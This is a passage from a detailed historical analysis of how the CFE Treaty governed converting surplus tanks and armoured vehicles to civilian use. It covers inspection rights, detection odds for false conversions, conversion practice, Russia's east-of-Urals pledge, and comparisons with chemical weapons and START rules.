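These options did not apply to conversion, so from then on a state converting a T-55 had to cut the gun closer to the breech than a state scrapping one. The looser gun rules for the PT-76 match options that the May decision had introduced for destroying heavy armament combat vehicles.

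The May decision also shows how limited the roof cut for conversion was. It allowed a state scrapping a tank to sever the whole front of the roof back to the rear edge of the turret aperture, at a depth of at least 500 millimetres, instead of cutting sections from the turret rim. For a T-55, the conversion cut reached only the middle of the aperture and could be as shallow as 200 millimetres.

On 29 June, the Joint Consultative Group (1993) allowed states to use the most thorough method, which was to put armoured combat vehicles through a large cutting machine. No remaining piece could be more than 500 millimetres wide, 500 millimetres high or 1,000 millimetres long. This reduced a BTR-60 to scrap metal, whereas conversion left it with an open top but still able to drive away from the reduction site.

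## Notifying, inspecting and certifying a converted vehicle

A state that converted armoured vehicles had to notify the other parties at each stage, and they could send inspectors to check the work. The treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* set out these rules and gave inspectors full access to the disabling cuts but much less to the rebuilding that followed. The Federation of American Scientists has put the protocol online with the US commentary on it, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*.

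### From the first notice to the last cut

Suppose a state wanted to turn twenty BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicles into fire engines and planned to start cutting on 1 March 1994. By the time the treaty took effect, the state had already told the other parties how many vehicles it meant to convert and where its reduction sites were. These included the sites for final conversion, where the disabled hulls would later be rebuilt as civilian machines.

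States reported their reductions in periods of 30 to 90 days at each site. If this state chose a 60-day period ending on 29 April, it had to give notice at least 15 days before work began, so by 14 February. The notice had to state:

- the site and its coordinates, with the planned start and end dates
- the estimated number and types of vehicle, and the military units or depots they came from
- the reduction procedure, and the kind of civilian machine that would result
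- where inspectors should enter the country, and by when they had to arrive to see the vehicles intact

Any other party could then inspect the cutting, and the converting state could not refuse. These visits did not count against the quotas that limited inspections of military units. The inspecting state had to give at least 96 hours' notice before its team arrived in the country. A team could have up to nine inspectors from one or more countries, but the host did not have to accept more than one team at a time at each site. The inspectors could come and go throughout the reporting period and for three days afterwards, in this case until 2 May, or they could stay and watch every cut.

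Inspectors who came at the start could copy the vehicles' factory serial numbers or add their own marks, then check for these when the work was finished. This let them confirm that the twenty cut hulls came from the twenty vehicles they had first seen. A history of the treaty hosted by the Federation of American Scientists describes this as the usual practice, because keeping a team at the site throughout was impractical and needlessly expensive.

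The state also had to keep a working register at the site, listing each vehicle's serial number and the dates work on it began and ended. Inspectors could read the register during their visit. The advance notice did not have to include serial numbers, so a team that arrived only at the end would depend on the register, which the inspected state had written, to link a hull to the original vehicle.

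Inspectors could bring tape measures, cameras and video equipment to check the cuts. They could measure any dimension in doubt, and one person from each side had to confirm the figure immediately. Before leaving, the team wrote a standard report listing the vehicles, the procedures and any serial numbers it had recorded. The host's escorts could add comments and had an hour to countersign. Each side kept a copy, and the Joint Consultative Group normally received one too. Nobody could publish the findings without the inspecting state's consent.

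The state had to notify the others within seven days of the end of the reporting period, by 6 May in this example, that it had finished. The notice gave the actual dates, the procedures, and the number and types of vehicle. The state also had to specify whether the hulls would then go to a reduction site for final conversion or to a storage site.

### Two stages in the accounts

This notice removed the twenty BMP-1s from the state's count. Article VIII required the state only to carry out the procedure and send the notice, so the vehicles counted as reduced even if no inspector had come.

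States still had to report the hulls in the annual exchange of information every 15 December. Each state had to list the sites where it held vehicles "reduced and awaiting conversion", with the sites' coordinates and the number of vehicles of each type, according to the American commentary on the exchange (on the same page as the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Helicopter Recategorization*). These vehicles were among the equipment that was outside the armed forces but still had potential military significance.

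If the state in the example stored its hulls over the winter, it would report them in December 1994, with figures valid for 1 January 1995. It could stop reporting them only after it had completed final conversion and notified the other states.

A state that changed its mind about rebuilding a hull had to destroy it by the deadline for conversion. It could not store the hull indefinitely or return it to the army. A BMP-1 had already lost its gun, turret and turret ring by this stage, so workers using the cutting method would only have to cut out the final drives to destroy it. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Reduction* says this duty is important because, together with the annual reports, it kept the state legally accountable for every disabled vehicle.

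The 40 months allowed for converting tanks ended with the reduction period on 17 November 1995, according to *Residual Level Validation Period*, another chapter of the history. The 64 months allowed for armoured combat vehicles ended on 17 November 1997.

The rule that a vehicle counted as reduced once disabled therefore helped states less with tanks than with armoured combat vehicles. A state could use disabled tanks to meet the interim targets of 25 and 60 per cent, but it still had to rebuild them all by the final date. With armoured combat vehicles, it could meet its ceiling in November 1995 by cutting the hulls, then take two more years to rebuild them. Under its original quota, the Soviet Union could have had up to 3,000 hulls that were cut but not yet rebuilt, all still able to drive.

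The right to inspect the results of conversion lasted for 24 months after the reduction period, so it expired on the later deadline. Inspectors could see a finished vehicle only in the three days after its completion date. A state that finished its last vehicles on the final day could therefore argue that any visit would come too late. The other parties could reply that Section VIII of the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* gives them a right to inspect fully converted vehicles and sets no end date. The two texts do not settle whether such a visit would be allowed.

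### Final conversion and the validation visit

Suppose the state now scheduled final conversion of the twenty hulls for 1 August to 30 September 1995. It again had to give 15 days' notice, but this time inspectors had no right to watch the work. They could only make a "validation" visit afterwards, to check that the vehicles had become the fire engines the state had declared.

Inspectors could not watch the final conversion, but this mattered less because they had already had the chance to watch workers disable the gun and cut away the armour. Still, during final conversion a workshop could add steel of any kind to the hull, as well as a water tank and hoses, and inspectors would see only the finished vehicle. The Protocol on Inspection does not give them a specific right to have panels removed from a converted vehicle, although it does for aircraft.

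The other parties also had to commit to a visit based on the completion date the state had notified in advance. Inspectors had to give 96 hours' notice, and they had to arrive and leave within the three days after that date, from 1 to 3 October in the example. Even a team that planned to arrive on the last day had to give notice by 29 September, before the work was due to end. The state's notice of completion might not arrive until 7 October, four days after the window had closed.

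Each converting state had to accept only ten validation visits a year from all the other parties combined. In principle, friendly states could have used up some or all of these visits. The treaty let a state inspect each ally's military units no more than five times a year, but that limit did not cover visits to reduction sites. The only protection was a general rule in Article XIV against inspecting allies to defeat the purpose of verification, and that intent would be hard to prove.

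### The chance of finding a false conversion

Suppose a state completes 30 batches in a year and one of them is false. The limit of ten visits means the other parties can visit only a third of the batches. If they choose these at random and their inspectors always recognise a false batch when they see it, the chance of catching the state is one in three.

More generally, if there are N batches, of which k are false, and inspectors visit n of them, the chance that they see at least one false batch is:

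P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that all n visits go to genuine batches. With 30 batches and ten visits, the results are:

| False batches | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 72% |
| 5 | 89% |

Ten visits would therefore probably expose a programme of cheating but would probably miss an isolated case. The figures are also too high, because a visiting team might not recognise a false batch. If it recognised one only half the time, the chance of catching a single false batch would fall from one in three to one in six.

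The converting state could also influence N, the number of batches. With one site and 90-day reporting periods, it would finish about four batches a year, and inspectors could see them all. With twenty sites, the most it could use at once, and 30-day periods, it could finish about 240. If one of those were false, ten visits would have only a 4 per cent chance of finding it.

But such small batches would limit how many vehicles the state could hide in each one. If the Soviet Union had spread its 3,000 armoured combat vehicles evenly over five years, with 240 batches a year, each batch would have held two or three vehicles. The state would have needed about 24 false batches to hide 60 vehicles in a year, and ten random visits would have had a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one of those batches.

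Inspectors could also find a false conversion later. When they visited a military unit or depot and the escorts said that a vehicle there had been reduced, the inspectors could examine it to confirm that workers had followed the procedures. The escorts could not easily avoid an examination by staying silent, because an unreduced tank at a military site would normally count towards the state's holdings.

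This right was of limited use for converted vehicles because routine inspections did not cover the quarries, fire stations and building sites where most of them should have been. A state could request a "challenge inspection" of any area of up to 65 square kilometres, but the host could refuse if it gave reasonable assurance that the area held no treaty-limited weapons. None of these rights applied east of the Urals, where the Soviet Union had promised further reductions outside the treaty.

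### What inspectors could and could not establish

American teams led 110 missions to reduction sites, according to the history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, and formally recorded an "ambiguity" in only four. An ambiguity was a factual question that the escorts could not settle during the visit. All four concerned the rule that a state must present each vehicle as a complete assembly. The rule also applied to conversion, but in all four cases the state was destroying the vehicles.

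The earliest case was at Dabrowa Gornicza in Poland in October 1992. The Poles had taken 43 T-55 tanks apart and stacked the pieces, because they said this made the tanks easier to transport and smash. The inspectors could not tell whether the pieces came from 43 tanks or from a store of spare parts. They recorded the components' serial numbers, watched the smashing for three days, and confirmed that the Poles had reduced all 43 tanks. Poland later began presenting its tanks assembled.

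Two of the cases arose at Trencin in Slovakia in 1993 and involved armoured personnel carriers without turrets. In September, six of 50 OT-64s lacked the turrets shown in the photographs states had exchanged under the treaty. Czech escorts explained that technicians had removed the turrets before the treaty was signed, as part of a programme to modify BMP-1s. In November, ten of 38 OT-62s had no turrets, and the Slovak escorts said that only one version of the vehicle had ever had one. The Joint Consultative Group later added "OT-62, without turret" to the list of recognised equipment.

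The last case was at Novy Jicin in the Czech Republic in March 1994. Technicians had already dismantled 15 T-55s and started on 14 more. All the required parts were there, but they were no longer assembled into tanks.

In each case, inspectors could see the vehicle and what workers did to it. They had more trouble establishing its history, for which they relied on photographs, serial numbers and the host's explanation. At Szabadszallas in Hungary in March 1993, an American team found 18 T-34 tanks without breech blocks. The Hungarians produced documents showing that an ironworks had destroyed 86 breech blocks in July 1989. The team leader had only these documents as evidence, but he accepted the explanation and recorded a comment instead of an ambiguity.

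Four ambiguities in 110 missions is a low rate, which suggests the instructions were clear enough for both sides to agree on what a proper reduction looked like. The rate is weak evidence about final conversion, because inspectors could not watch that work. It also does not measure successful concealment, since inspectors could record only the problems they noticed.

Inspectors could also have trouble confirming reductions when another team had already been to the site. The host had to keep the remains of reduced equipment for three days after the reporting period, but could dispose of them sooner once an inspection was complete. In autumn 1993, a NATO team came to Trencin to confirm the destruction of 50 OT-64s. A Hungarian team had confirmed 44 of them nine days earlier, and the NATO team had no definite proof of its own that the Slovaks had reduced them.

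NATO and former Warsaw Pact states had competed for inspection visits several times before the Trencin case. The former Warsaw Pact states wanted to inspect their neighbours, and the treaty allowed it, but NATO governments had expected to confirm all the Eastern reductions themselves. In January 1993, NATO proposed that Eastern inspectors join Western-led teams instead of leading their own inspections of states in their group. It also agreed to share its database of reduction inspections. These arrangements reduced the competition, but the Trencin case shows that they did not end it.

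### Certification of aircraft and helicopters

The treaty used the word "certification" only for aircraft and helicopters that lost certain weapons or equipment but could stay in military service. It covered two kinds of machine:

- **Combat-capable trainer aircraft**, which a state could reclassify as unarmed trainers. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reclassification* of these aircraft distinguishes those that a state would disarm and certify from those that it would certify alone. No more than 130 could be MiG-25Us, a Soviet type.
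- **Multi-purpose attack helicopters**, which perform several military tasks and can fire guided weapons. A state could recategorise them as combat support helicopters, which the treaty did not limit.

To convert a helicopter, technicians had to remove the aiming and fire-control systems for guided weapons, including the wiring, and make the special mountings unusable for such weapons. The helicopter could keep guns and unguided rockets. The state had to give the other parties a list of the components it would remove and photographs of each component's position before and after removal.

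As with final conversion, inspectors could not watch the work, but they had much better access to the result. They could enter the cockpit and interior, check the serial number, and require the escorts to remove panels covering the places where components and wiring had been. They could also ask to see a helicopter's weapon systems switched on, although the host could refuse. The closer examination made sense because missing wiring, unlike a missing turret, is not obvious from outside.

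| | Disabling cuts | Final conversion | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could inspectors watch the work? | Yes | No | No |
| Annual limit on visits | None | Ten | None |
| Time allowed at the site | Whole reporting period, plus three days | Three days after the completion date | Two days, unless the parties agreed otherwise |
| Serial numbers in the advance notice? | Not required | Not required | Required |
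| Specific right to have panels removed? | No | No | Yes |

Other states could also hold up the certification of an aircraft or helicopter. If any party reported an ambiguity within 30 days of receiving the completion notice, the aircraft or helicopter stayed on the count until the parties had resolved the ambiguity. The American commentary on helicopters points out that one state could delay or even prevent a certification by raising an objection and refusing to settle it, although the parties could take the dispute to the Joint Consultative Group. Section VIII has no such rule for converted vehicles. If an inspector doubted that a disabled BMP-1 had started out as a complete vehicle, the question went into the report, but this did not automatically put the BMP-1 back on the count.

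## What states converted in practice

States seem to have converted few of the vehicles they gave up under the treaty, although the main accounts of the reductions do not give a number. Scrapping and export were usually cheaper than conversion, and sometimes profitable. The Soviet Union separately promised to destroy or convert 14,500 weapons east of the Urals, which Russia did late and on easier terms.

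### The number of conversions

By November 1995, the parties had reduced 18,295 tanks and 17,435 armoured combat vehicles, according to *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (Wallner 1997). Including artillery, aircraft and helicopters, they had reduced 47,424 weapons, or 95 per cent of what the treaty required. Wallner does not separate conversion from destruction, and neither does the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute (SIPRI 1997), which lists each state's reductions up to January 1997.

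Governments should have the missing figures, because after each reduction period states sent notices that gave the procedures they had used. A full set of these notices would be enough to count the conversions.

The quotas set an upper limit on how many weapons were converted. Germany, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria made most of the reductions in tanks and armoured combat vehicles. If each had used its whole quota, they would have converted about 1,900 tanks and 4,900 armoured combat vehicles, or 10 and 28 per cent of the totals for November 1995. The result is almost the same if the Soviet successor states shared a single quota.

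The true figures were probably much lower. Renner (1996), in *Cost of Disarmament*, a study for the Bonn International Center for Conversion (BICC), calls conversion "a very limited option, used mainly by Russia". He was writing about surplus conventional weapons in general and gives no count for Russia. He also found it unclear how much of the treaty surplus the states had destroyed, since they had exported, relocated or recategorised some of it. The treaty history hosted by FAS reports that most states chose to cut up their equipment.

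Changes in the number of weapons states held cannot fill the gap. Between July 1992 and November 1995, the parties' declared holdings fell by 64,854 weapons, according to FAS's *Residual Levels*. That is about 17,000 more than they reduced under the treaty, partly because the United States withdrew forces from Europe and other states exported weapons.

There is more detail for Germany, which had to dispose of most of the East German army's equipment. *Coping with Surplus Weapons* (Bowers, Laurance and colleagues, 1995), another BICC study, lists what the German armed forces did with equipment they did not want. The list includes scrapping, export, foreign aid, static display and target practice, but not rebuilding tanks as civilian machines. Some vehicles may still have been converted to civilian use, because a government-owned company sold equipment after partly or completely demilitarising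 it.

Germany did make full use of a different alternative to scrapping, which was to use vehicles as targets. By the end of 1993, it had set aside 104 T-72 tanks and 86 PT-76s for its firing ranges, exactly the numbers allowed under the treaty's 2.5 per cent limit. German officials evidently knew the exceptions well and used them when they had a purpose for the vehicles.

### Civilian vehicles on military hulls

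The history hosted by FAS includes a photograph captioned "Reduction by conversion to nonmilitary equipment" but does not identify the vehicle or its new owner. It mentions bulldozers only as an example of what the treaty permitted. Neither this history nor the BICC studies trace a converted tank to a civilian user, such as a quarry or a fire station, so it is hard to know how well the converted tanks worked.

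Civilian machines built on tank hulls exist, but most of them may have no connection to the treaty. Reform.news' *State Military Industry Committee Presents "Fire Tank"* describes a recent example, a tracked fire engine called the GPM-72. The 140th Repair Plant in Belarus builds it, and it carries up to 10 tonnes of water. Its makers say its armoured hull protects the crew from explosions and fragments at burning ammunition and fuel depots.

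The GPM-72 does not count as a conversion under the treaty, because it came long after the 1995 deadline for rebuilding tanks. It is also marketed on the feature that the treaty required workers to cut open.

Ukraine's plans for Chernobyl may have run into the same problem. In 1996, its military wanted to use 159 tanks and 332 armoured personnel carriers at the nuclear power plant instead of scrapping them, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Surplus Tanks Wanted for Chernobyl*. A Ukrainian general argued that the treaty should be adapted to Europe's "new realities".

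These numbers were within the quotas Ukraine would have had as a separate party, but the deadline for converting tanks had passed. The disabling cuts would also have opened the hulls, and the military presumably wanted closed hulls at Chernobyl as protection against radiation and dust. The general's proposal shows that Ukraine considered a civilian use, but not that it converted any vehicles.

A civilian label alone proves even less. In October 1991, harbour police in Hamburg seized a secret German shipment of East German weapons to Israel. Bowers and colleagues report that it included two complete Shilkas (tracked anti-aircraft guns) declared as "agricultural machines".

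### Why scrapping and export were more attractive

In *Conversion and the Integration of Economic and Security Dimensions* (1995), an earlier BICC report, Laurance and Wulf called civilian reuse the "most constructive" way to deal with surplus weapons, but expected it to be limited. Their examples of equipment civilians could use were radar, satellites, helicopters and trucks. They did not list tanks. Their general explanation was that military equipment is built to demanding specifications, which make it inefficient and expensive for other work.

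A tank's engine, transmission and suspension are designed to move a heavily armoured vehicle quickly over rough ground, while a bulldozer works slowly and a crane spends much of its time standing still. The owner of a converted tank would have to pay for fuel to move the remaining armour and for tracks and spare parts made for an army. The BICC studies do not give running costs for a converted tank, so the size of these extra costs is uncertain. They would matter least for work in deep mud or snow, where an ordinary lorry or wheeled tractor might get stuck.

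Germany's experience with ordinary military vehicles supports Laurance and Wulf's distinction, because relief organisations could use trucks with little or no rebuilding. According to Bowers and colleagues, Germany sent trucks, tents and medical equipment from East German stocks abroad as humanitarian aid. In some cases it also gave away the trucks that had carried the aid, because German law would have made them relatively expensive to destroy.

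Estimates of the cost of destroying equipment vary widely. Renner reports that Germany spent DM 864 million on destruction under the treaty from 1991 to 1994, while Wallner puts the cost of Germany's reductions at more than DM 100 million. Germany reduced 8,586 weapons, so the average is about DM 100,000 per weapon using Renner's figure and about DM 12,000 using Wallner's. Renner and Wallner probably counted different things. Renner warns that government records were poor and that most estimates leave out the pay of soldiers who did the work.

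Converting weapons still meant paying to cut them, while destroying them became cheaper in 1993. The Joint Consultative Group approved simpler methods of destroying tanks after Russian soldiers demonstrated them to foreign observers near Saint Petersburg, according to *Cost of TLE Reductions*. Poland dropped an eight-ton steel ball on its surplus weapons until they broke.

Some states recovered their costs by selling the weapons for scrap. From 1992 to 1994, Spain spent 610 million pesetas on reductions and earned about 2 billion from reused materials, according to Renner. The Czech Republic had spent $2 million by early 1994, apparently with no net cost. StrategyPage's *Peace Time* (2009) describes a small German company that took apart more than 14,000 armoured vehicles in 18 years for scrap and spare parts. About half came from the East German army. A state with access to such a business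 could make money from a tank without finding a buyer who would use it as a vehicle.

**Export.** Selling a working weapon was usually better still. Bowers and colleagues report that German officials found it cheaper and faster to send equipment to a country that would pay for the transport, and perhaps for the weapon, than to store and then destroy it. Shortly before reunification, East Germany agreed to sell an American dealer 1,200 T-55 tanks for $10,000 each and 200 T-72s for $200,000 each. The sale probably never went through, because either side could withdraw if it failed to get the necessary licences.

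At these prices, a state that converted a T-55 gave up a possible $10,000 from export. If cutting the tank for conversion cost nearly $9,000, Belarus's average estimate per weapon, then to match the return from export, the finished machine would have had to be worth about $19,000 more than the cost of rebuilding it. For a T-72, the difference would have been about $209,000. These figures are approximate because the Belarusian average also covers artillery and aircraft.

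Export was open to abuse. Wallner points out that several states declared equipment "designated for export" so that they would have less to reduce. He considers it morally questionable at best to disarm Europe by arming other regions. According to SIPRI, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Slovakia faced claims that they had set equipment aside for export instead of destroying it.

According to the history hosted by FAS, NATO members also transferred 2,450 tanks to one another, of which 1,994 were American. The recipients took on the duty to reduce an equal number, so the poorer members received newer tanks and scrapped older ones. The United States itself destroyed only 639 tanks, all M-47s, which were not eligible for conversion.

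Belarus had far fewer options. In February 1995, President Alexander Lukashenko stopped all reductions, and his government said it would rather sell its surplus tanks than pay to destroy them. Western governments had resisted a general fund for reductions, although the United States had promised Belarus and Ukraine $5 million each in 1994. According to Wallner, work resumed that autumn after Germany promised help and sent the first technical assistance. This was too late for Belarus to meet the November deadline. Since the government could not afford to destroy its tanks, it was also unlikely to pay to convert them to civilian use.

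### The pledge on equipment east of the Urals

In 1989 and 1990, while the treaty was still under negotiation, the Soviet Union moved about 57,300 weapons and other pieces of equipment east of the Urals, where the ceilings would not apply, according to SIPRI. FAS's *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* explains that the move was legal because nobody had yet signed the treaty. But it looked like an attempt to avoid destroying the equipment. The Soviet Union had also transferred 6,289 weapons to naval infantry, coastal defence and other special units. Other parties saw this transfer as a serious breach, and many of them, including the United States, suspended ratification.

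To settle the dispute, the Soviet government pledged to the Joint Consultative Group on 14 June 1991 that it would destroy 14,500 of the weapons east of the Urals or convert them to civilian equipment by the end of 1995. This was about a quarter of what it had moved. The other parties had no right to inspect the work, and Moscow promised only to provide enough visible evidence that the weapons were gone.

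Russia took over the pledge and made slow progress. In January 1995, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress that it had "serious concern" about the pace of the reductions and the evidence for them. The table shows how far Russia had got by the original deadline and sixteen months later. The counts for November 1995 are calculated from Renner's percentages, and those for March 1997 are from SIPRI.

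| Class | Pledged | Reduced by November 1995 | Reduced by March 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 6,000 | 1,140 (19%) | 2,733 (46%) |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 1,500 | 600 (40%) | 1,837 (122%) |
| Artillery | 7,000 | 2,730 (39%) | 4,289 (61%) |
| Total | 14,500 | 4,470 (31%) | 8,859 (61%) |

Wallner reports that Russia had reduced 2,500 tanks and armoured combat vehicles by late 1995, compared with 1,740 in SIPRI's table, though he also puts overall progress at about a third. Without inspections, outsiders had little way to tell which figure was right. The table also combines destruction and conversion, so it is unclear whether Russia converted any of these weapons to civilian use.

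Six weeks before the deadline, the Russian general Dmitri Kharchenko told the Joint Consultative Group that Russia would miss it because the work was too expensive, and asked for three more years. He also argued that the equipment was no threat because weather and lack of maintenance had made it useless.

Russia estimated that finishing the job would cost about 100 billion roubles, or $21 million, according to Renner. That is roughly $2,000 for each of the 10,000 remaining weapons, much less than Belarus's estimate for its own. The total was small compared with German spending on reductions, but Russia was short of money for its armed forces generally. It had also made clear that it would rather let surplus tanks rust than pay to cut them up.

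At the treaty's first review conference, in May 1996, the other parties largely accepted this. They agreed to a new Russian declaration that extended the deadline to 2000 and allowed Russia to show in several ways that it had destroyed weapons or made them unusable. One was to expose tanks and armoured combat vehicles to "the influence of atmospheric factors". In practice, Russia would leave them outside with their hatches and engine covers open, and invite foreign experts to examine them, at the experts' own expense, before scrapping them.

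The declaration also relaxed the target for tanks. If Russia eliminated fewer than 6,000, it could make up for as many as 2,300 of the missing tanks by eliminating the same number of armoured combat vehicles beyond the original 1,500. It would still have to eliminate those tanks later, at a pace that depended on their remaining service life and the money available. Wallner notes that the conference's chairman felt it necessary to state that the arrangement did not affect other arms control obligations.

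Russia did better on a related commitment, which was legally binding. It had to reduce 1,255 weapons outside the treaty area to match those of its naval infantry and coastal defence forces inside it, and it had reduced them all by January 1997, according to SIPRI. The larger pledge was only politically binding, which may have mattered, but it was also more than ten times as large.

The reasons for accepting decay were mainly practical. Most of the equipment that Russia had dealt with by late 1995 was obsolete, and the pledge gave the other parties no right to demand access to the depots. The new arrangement allowed them to send experts, and SIPRI reports that Western teams later confirmed that Russia was keeping to its terms.

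Decay, though, disabled a tank much less effectively than the cuts the treaty required for conversion. Rain and frost would ruin the engine, wiring and sights long before they did much harm to the gun or the thick armour. Russia could also stop the decay by closing the hatches, and inspectors could not tell by measuring a rusting tank whether it was past repair.

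## Keeping converted equipment from returning to military use

A converted vehicle left the reduction site under its own power, so the CFE Treaty used three measures to keep it out of the army: disabling cuts, a duty to rebuild or destroy each hull by a deadline, and a ban on service with conventional armed forces. Once the state had reported final conversion complete, only the cuts and the ban remained, and the other parties had almost no way to check compliance with the ban.

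### Gaps after the final notice

Nobody had to track a vehicle after final conversion. Under the Protocol on Inspection, a state had to tell the others the permanent location of any tank it used as a target or put on static display, even a museum tank with concrete in its engine compartment. It did not have to report who received a converted vehicle or where they would use it, so a bulldozer on a working T-55 hull had no recorded location. The rules were stricter for recategorised helicopters, and the state had to name the unit or location that would receive each one.

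The validation visits could not fill this gap, because an inspector at the reduction site could confirm that a machine was a crane but could not tell who would be operating it a year later.

Section VIII of the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* bars converted vehicles from "the conventional armed forces of a State Party". The treaty treats internal security organisations, such as interior ministry troops, as separate from those forces, so a state could argue that interior troops were free to use a converted BTR-60 as a transport vehicle. The other parties could reply that this was not a "non-military" purpose, and the text does not settle the point. But interior troops had little reason to want a BTR-60 without a roof, because the treaty did not limit how many intact armoured personnel carriers they could hold.

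Civil defence troops were a more awkward case, since they had a real use for fire engines and rescue vehicles. The Soviet Union had already given such units some of the 6,289 weapons whose transfer delayed ratification, according to the treaty history hosted by FAS, which also lists the Strategic Rocket Forces among the recipients. The parties could easily have had the same quarrel over converted vehicles.

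Some civilian purposes also have military uses, so an army could benefit from converted vehicles without owning them. For example, a state-owned construction company could dig positions for the army with bulldozers that never formally entered military service. The state could also requisition the vehicles in a crisis. That would break the ban, but a state preparing for war might not care.

**Export.** Section VIII does not mention sales. The ban applies to the forces of "a State Party", so its wording does not cover the army of a country outside the treaty, which could buy a converted BTR-60 and weld a new roof onto it. Again, it was easier to supply such an army with intact weapons, which states could export.

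The treaty's limits on each state's weapons gave some further protection. If a state restored a converted tank, it would meet the treaty's definition of a battle tank again and count towards the state's limit. A state with room under its limit could keep an undamaged tank instead, and a state without room would have to hide the restored one. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the reduction rules also records the negotiators' agreement that states could not keep parts such as the old turret to make new treaty-limited weapons.

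The gaps mattered most for vehicles that an army could use without restoring them, such as an open-topped BTR-60. Once reduced, it no longer counted towards the ceiling, so only the ban kept it out of the army.

Also, unlike the cuts, a ban lasts only as long as a state remains in the treaty. When Russia withdrew in November 2023, it no longer had a treaty obligation to keep converted vehicles out of its army.

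### Russia's return of stored tanks to service

Uncut tanks are much easier to return to military use. A week before states signed the CFE Treaty in 1990, the Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control* warned that the weapons the Soviet Union had moved east of the Urals could be rushed back to Europe in a crisis if they were well maintained. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, was arguing for tougher terms, but its condition about maintenance was reasonable. General Kharchenko's assurance in 1995 that weather and neglect had made the weapons useless implied that they no longer met it.

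Since invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has taken thousands of old armoured vehicles out of storage. These are not necessarily the ones Kharchenko described. Russia had scrapped some of those, and by 2022 its reserve included T-90 tanks, which entered service only after the treaty was signed. Still, the withdrawals show that a state can bring weapons back after decades in storage if it has not cut them up.

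The table uses counts from *Only 35% of Russia’s strategic tank reserves remain after three years*, an October 2025 Euromaidan Press report based on open-source analysis.

| Class | In storage before the invasion | Withdrawn by October 2025 | Share withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 7,342 | 4,804 | 65% |
| Infantry fighting and airborne combat vehicles | 7,723 | 4,931 | 64% |
| Personnel carriers, reconnaissance and similar vehicles | 11,198 | 6,160 | 55% |
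| Artillery | 23,602 | 14,483 | 61% |

These figures leave out any tanks kept in garages, and a vehicle withdrawn from storage may still be waiting for repair. About 5,600 of the 7,342 tanks, or three-quarters, belonged to model families that the CFE Treaty allowed states to convert: the T-54 and T-55, T-62, T-64 and T-72.

By June 2026, Russia had restored or begun restoring most of the 5,100 usable tanks among some 7,200 in storage, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia revived “previously unrecoverable” engines to restore 5,100 Cold War tanks*. The other 2,100 or so were either too badly damaged to be worth repairing or were T-64s, which Russian forces are not equipped to operate. If the earlier count of 752 T-64s is right, only about 1,350 tanks, fewer than one in five, were too damaged to be worth repairing.

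Engines had been the main obstacle for around 1,000 T-72As, a model from 1979. In September 2024, a representative of Russian industry told a parliamentary committee about a programme to rebuild "previously unrecoverable" 780-horsepower engines, but it was expected to supply only about 100. In December, the defence ministry hired a plant near Saint Petersburg to refurbish a more powerful engine that also fits the T-72A.

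Russia considered even older tanks worth repairing. Mil.in.ua's *Russia plans to return 800 Т-62 tanks to service* describes a contract for a repair plant near Chita, in eastern Siberia, to overhaul about 800 T-62s in three years, although Russia had retired the model in the 2000s. The plan included thermal sights and extra armour, but the added weight would make an already underpowered tank slower.

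Kharchenko may have been right that much of the equipment could not fight in 1995. But a tank that won't start can often be repaired, and Russia found the money for repairs once it was losing tanks in a major war. Decades in the open had ruined engines, but a factory can rebuild or replace those. A T-72 with the CFE cuts would have needed a new turret and extensive work on the hull, as well as any engine repairs.

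### Chemical weapons plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, set a stricter standard for conversion and required years of inspection afterward. States had to destroy the plants where they had made chemical weapons, but could ask to convert one "in exceptional cases of compelling need". The member states decided each request together, on the recommendation of a smaller Executive Council. The requesting state had to justify the conversion and submit a plan describing the new activity, the chemicals involved and the buildings the state wanted to keep.

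To convert a plant, the state had to destroy all the specialised equipment and remove any features of the buildings that distinguished them from ordinary civilian ones. The plant could not then make or use chemicals on the Convention's first two schedules, which cover chemical warfare agents and important precursors. Article V also requires that a converted plant be no easier to turn back to weapons production than any other civilian plant that does not work with the most restricted chemicals.

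For the next ten years, inspectors could enter the plant at any time. They could inspect every area and piece of equipment and take samples to test for prohibited chemicals. The state also had to report each year on what the plant was doing. After the ten years, the Executive Council decided which checks should continue. States declared 97 production plants, destroyed 74 and converted 23.

Vehicles converted under the CFE Treaty would not meet the Convention's standard. A bulldozer built on a T-55 hull is much closer to being a tank than an ordinary bulldozer, and a converted BTR-60 is closer to being a personnel carrier than a lorry is. The Convention's drafters could set a stricter standard because a chemical plant without its specialised equipment is much like many other plants. A tank's hull was designed throughout for war, so a state that removed everything military about it would have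 little left to convert.

Continued inspection was also more practical for chemical plants than for converted vehicles. Inspectors had to revisit 23 fixed sites, whereas the Soviet Union alone could have converted more than 3,700 vehicles under the CFE Treaty and spread them among quarries and fire stations across the country. Tracking them all would have been expensive, and many would have posed little threat. An annual list of owners and serial numbers, with a few random visits, would have been cheaper.

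### Submarines and bombers

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on drastic physical changes in the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I). The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination* (1996) sets out the rules for ballistic missile submarines. For a submarine's launchers to stop counting under the treaty, a state could remove the whole missile section. It could instead cut out all the launch tubes, along with the parts of the hull they passed through, and cut each tube in two.

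The submarine could then go back to sea in another role, but only with a new section that had no missile tubes. It had to look different from a missile submarine in satellite images, and it could not have any vertical tube wide enough for the country's smallest submarine-launched missile. The other side could therefore keep checking it from space without asking for access.

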